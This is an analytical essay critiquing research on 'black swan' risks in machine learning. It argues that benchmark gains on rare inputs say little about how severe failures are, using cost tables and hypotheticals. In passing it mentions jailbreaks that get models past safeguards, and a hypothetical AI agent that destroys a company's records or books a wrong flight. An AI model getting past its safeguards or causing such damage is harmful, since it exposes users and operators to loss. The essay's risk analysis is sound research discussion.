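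Jin and Lee's real-world example conflates rare inputs with extreme harms. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, and Jin and Lee say that this "perfectly illustrates a black swan scenario: a small-probability exploit". They don't say how much harm the jailbreaks did, and a jailbreak that produces a rude poem is as much a small-probability exploit as one that produces instructions for a weapon. It's also doubtful that jailbreaks are rare, since another footnote in the paper reports that new ones often appear within days of an update. Their second example, attacks on power grids and water systems, is stronger because they point to the growing number of connections between components.

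### The argument, step by step

The 2021 agenda doesn't lay out its argument formally, but the section on black swans seems to rely on these steps:

1. Machine learning systems encounter a great many situations that are each rare.
2. They fail more often in those situations.
3. Some of those failures cause extreme losses.
4. Making systems robust to unusual situations therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe.

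The stop signs are good evidence that systems encounter many rare situations, at least in open environments such as roads or the internet.

There is also good evidence that models fail more often on rare inputs, although some rare categories are easy to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even self-driving cars trained on petabytes of driving data were not robust to unusual road scenes. Systems have improved a great deal since 2021, but they can still do worse on rare inputs than on common ones.

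The claim about extreme losses needs more support. Its best defence is that the section is explicitly about "open-world high-stakes environments". If a system runs a power grid, the stakes are extreme whether or not its inputs are rare. On this reading, the argument is that dangerous systems will encounter strange situations and some of them will fail badly. That is reasonable, but it means the severity comes from the environment rather than from the rarity of the inputs. The natural first question would then be how much damage a failure could do, before how strange the inputs are, and the stop sign would be a poor example of the worst that could happen.

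Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a more general defence. They object to requiring researchers to tie their work directly to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes and seldom follow a simple path from a single "root cause". It is still reasonable to ask for a linking condition, because researchers can state one without identifying a root cause or predicting the exact sequence of events. "These servers depend on one another, so a failure in one can overload the rest" is a linking condition, and it describes the kind of feedback Hendrycks and Mazeika have in mind. They also recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and coupling components loosely so that failures don't cascade. Both measures reduce severity whether the trigger is rare or common.

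### What a better score is worth

The last step, from robustness to safety from catastrophe, matters most in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues rate the importance of each research problem from one to three. They give black swans and tail risks a two, which means that progress directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes. They also propose benchmarks of unusual and extreme situations. A researcher who raises a model's score on such a benchmark might well claim to have made a catastrophe less likely.

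Suppose a company's AI agent handles a million requests a year, of which 10,000 are unusual. It gets 20 per cent of the unusual ones wrong, and each mistake costs $100, for a total of $200,000 a year. About once in 1,000 years, it also destroys the company's records, which costs $1 billion, or an average of $1 million a year. After retraining, it gets only 5 per cent of unusual requests wrong, which reduces the cost of those mistakes to $50,000 a year.

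| | Before retraining | After, if only unusual requests can destroy the records | After, if only ordinary requests can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on unusual requests | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Yearly cost of small mistakes | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly cost of losing the records | $1 million | $250,000 | $1 million |

The middle column shows the case in which the disaster becomes rarer in the same proportion as the small mistakes. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to find out which case it is in. A bigger benchmark wouldn't help much either. Even if only unusual requests can destroy the records, only one in ten million unusual requests does, so a test with 10,000 of them would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including one that does.

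The strongest argument for the middle column is that broad generalisation helps with everything. A model that copes with many kinds of unfamiliar situations has probably learned something general, which should also help in dangerous situations that no benchmark contains. Hendrycks and Mazeika give this some support. They note that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large and general dataset, improves both accuracy and several measures of robustness. They also show that more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies. If a general improvement cuts the failure rate in every category by three quarters, extreme losses that start with such failures become a quarter as common, although the worst of them are as large as before.

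But general ability doesn't prevent every kind of failure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. Greater skill would help this assistant complete the wrong booking. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue more broadly that a more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily but can also act more destructively, or help a malicious user do so. They conclude that a better safety score doesn't necessarily mean better safety overall.

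A related dispute concerns what the benchmarks measure. Jin and Lee cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. A defender of broad generalisation could accept the correlation and reply that capability does make systems safer. The correlation can't settle whether it does, because it holds between two sets of test scores, and neither measures how much harm failures cause.

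Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers report a method's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety, and aim to improve the balance between them. This would show when an apparent safety gain is only a capability gain. It wouldn't show whether the gain comes from preventing nuisances or disasters, since a better anomaly detector could improve the balance just by catching more harmless oddities.

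The antifragile approach has the same difficulty over time. Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average gap Δ shrinks as developers discover and fix its problems, and they expect lessons from small failures to help with large ones. A system might have 1,000 small faults that each cost $1,000 a year and one fault that costs $10 million once a century, for an expected cost of $1.1 million a year. Fixing 900 of the small faults lowers that by 82 per cent, to $200,000, so the system counts as antifragile, but the $10 million fault is still there. As with the fire insurer, developers can learn about large failures from small ones only if the two have causes in common.

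A better score can even increase the possible harm if operators respond by trusting the system more. If an agent's failure rate on unusual requests falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and its operator then raises its spending limit from $1,000 to $100,000, the agent fails half as often but the largest possible loss from each failure is a hundred times greater. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models earlier. They reply that many companies lack credible safety efforts, but they agree that researchers should guard against this effect.

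Some of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could measure severity more directly. They suggest simulated environments in which a random shock permanently changes later events, and others in which a system's outputs affect its surroundings and create feedback loops. If researchers recorded the total damage in each run instead of the share of correct answers, they could see whether a new method makes the largest losses smaller or only makes small ones less frequent. They would also need to run the same simulations with ordinary inputs to find out how much of the damage results from the inputs being rare.
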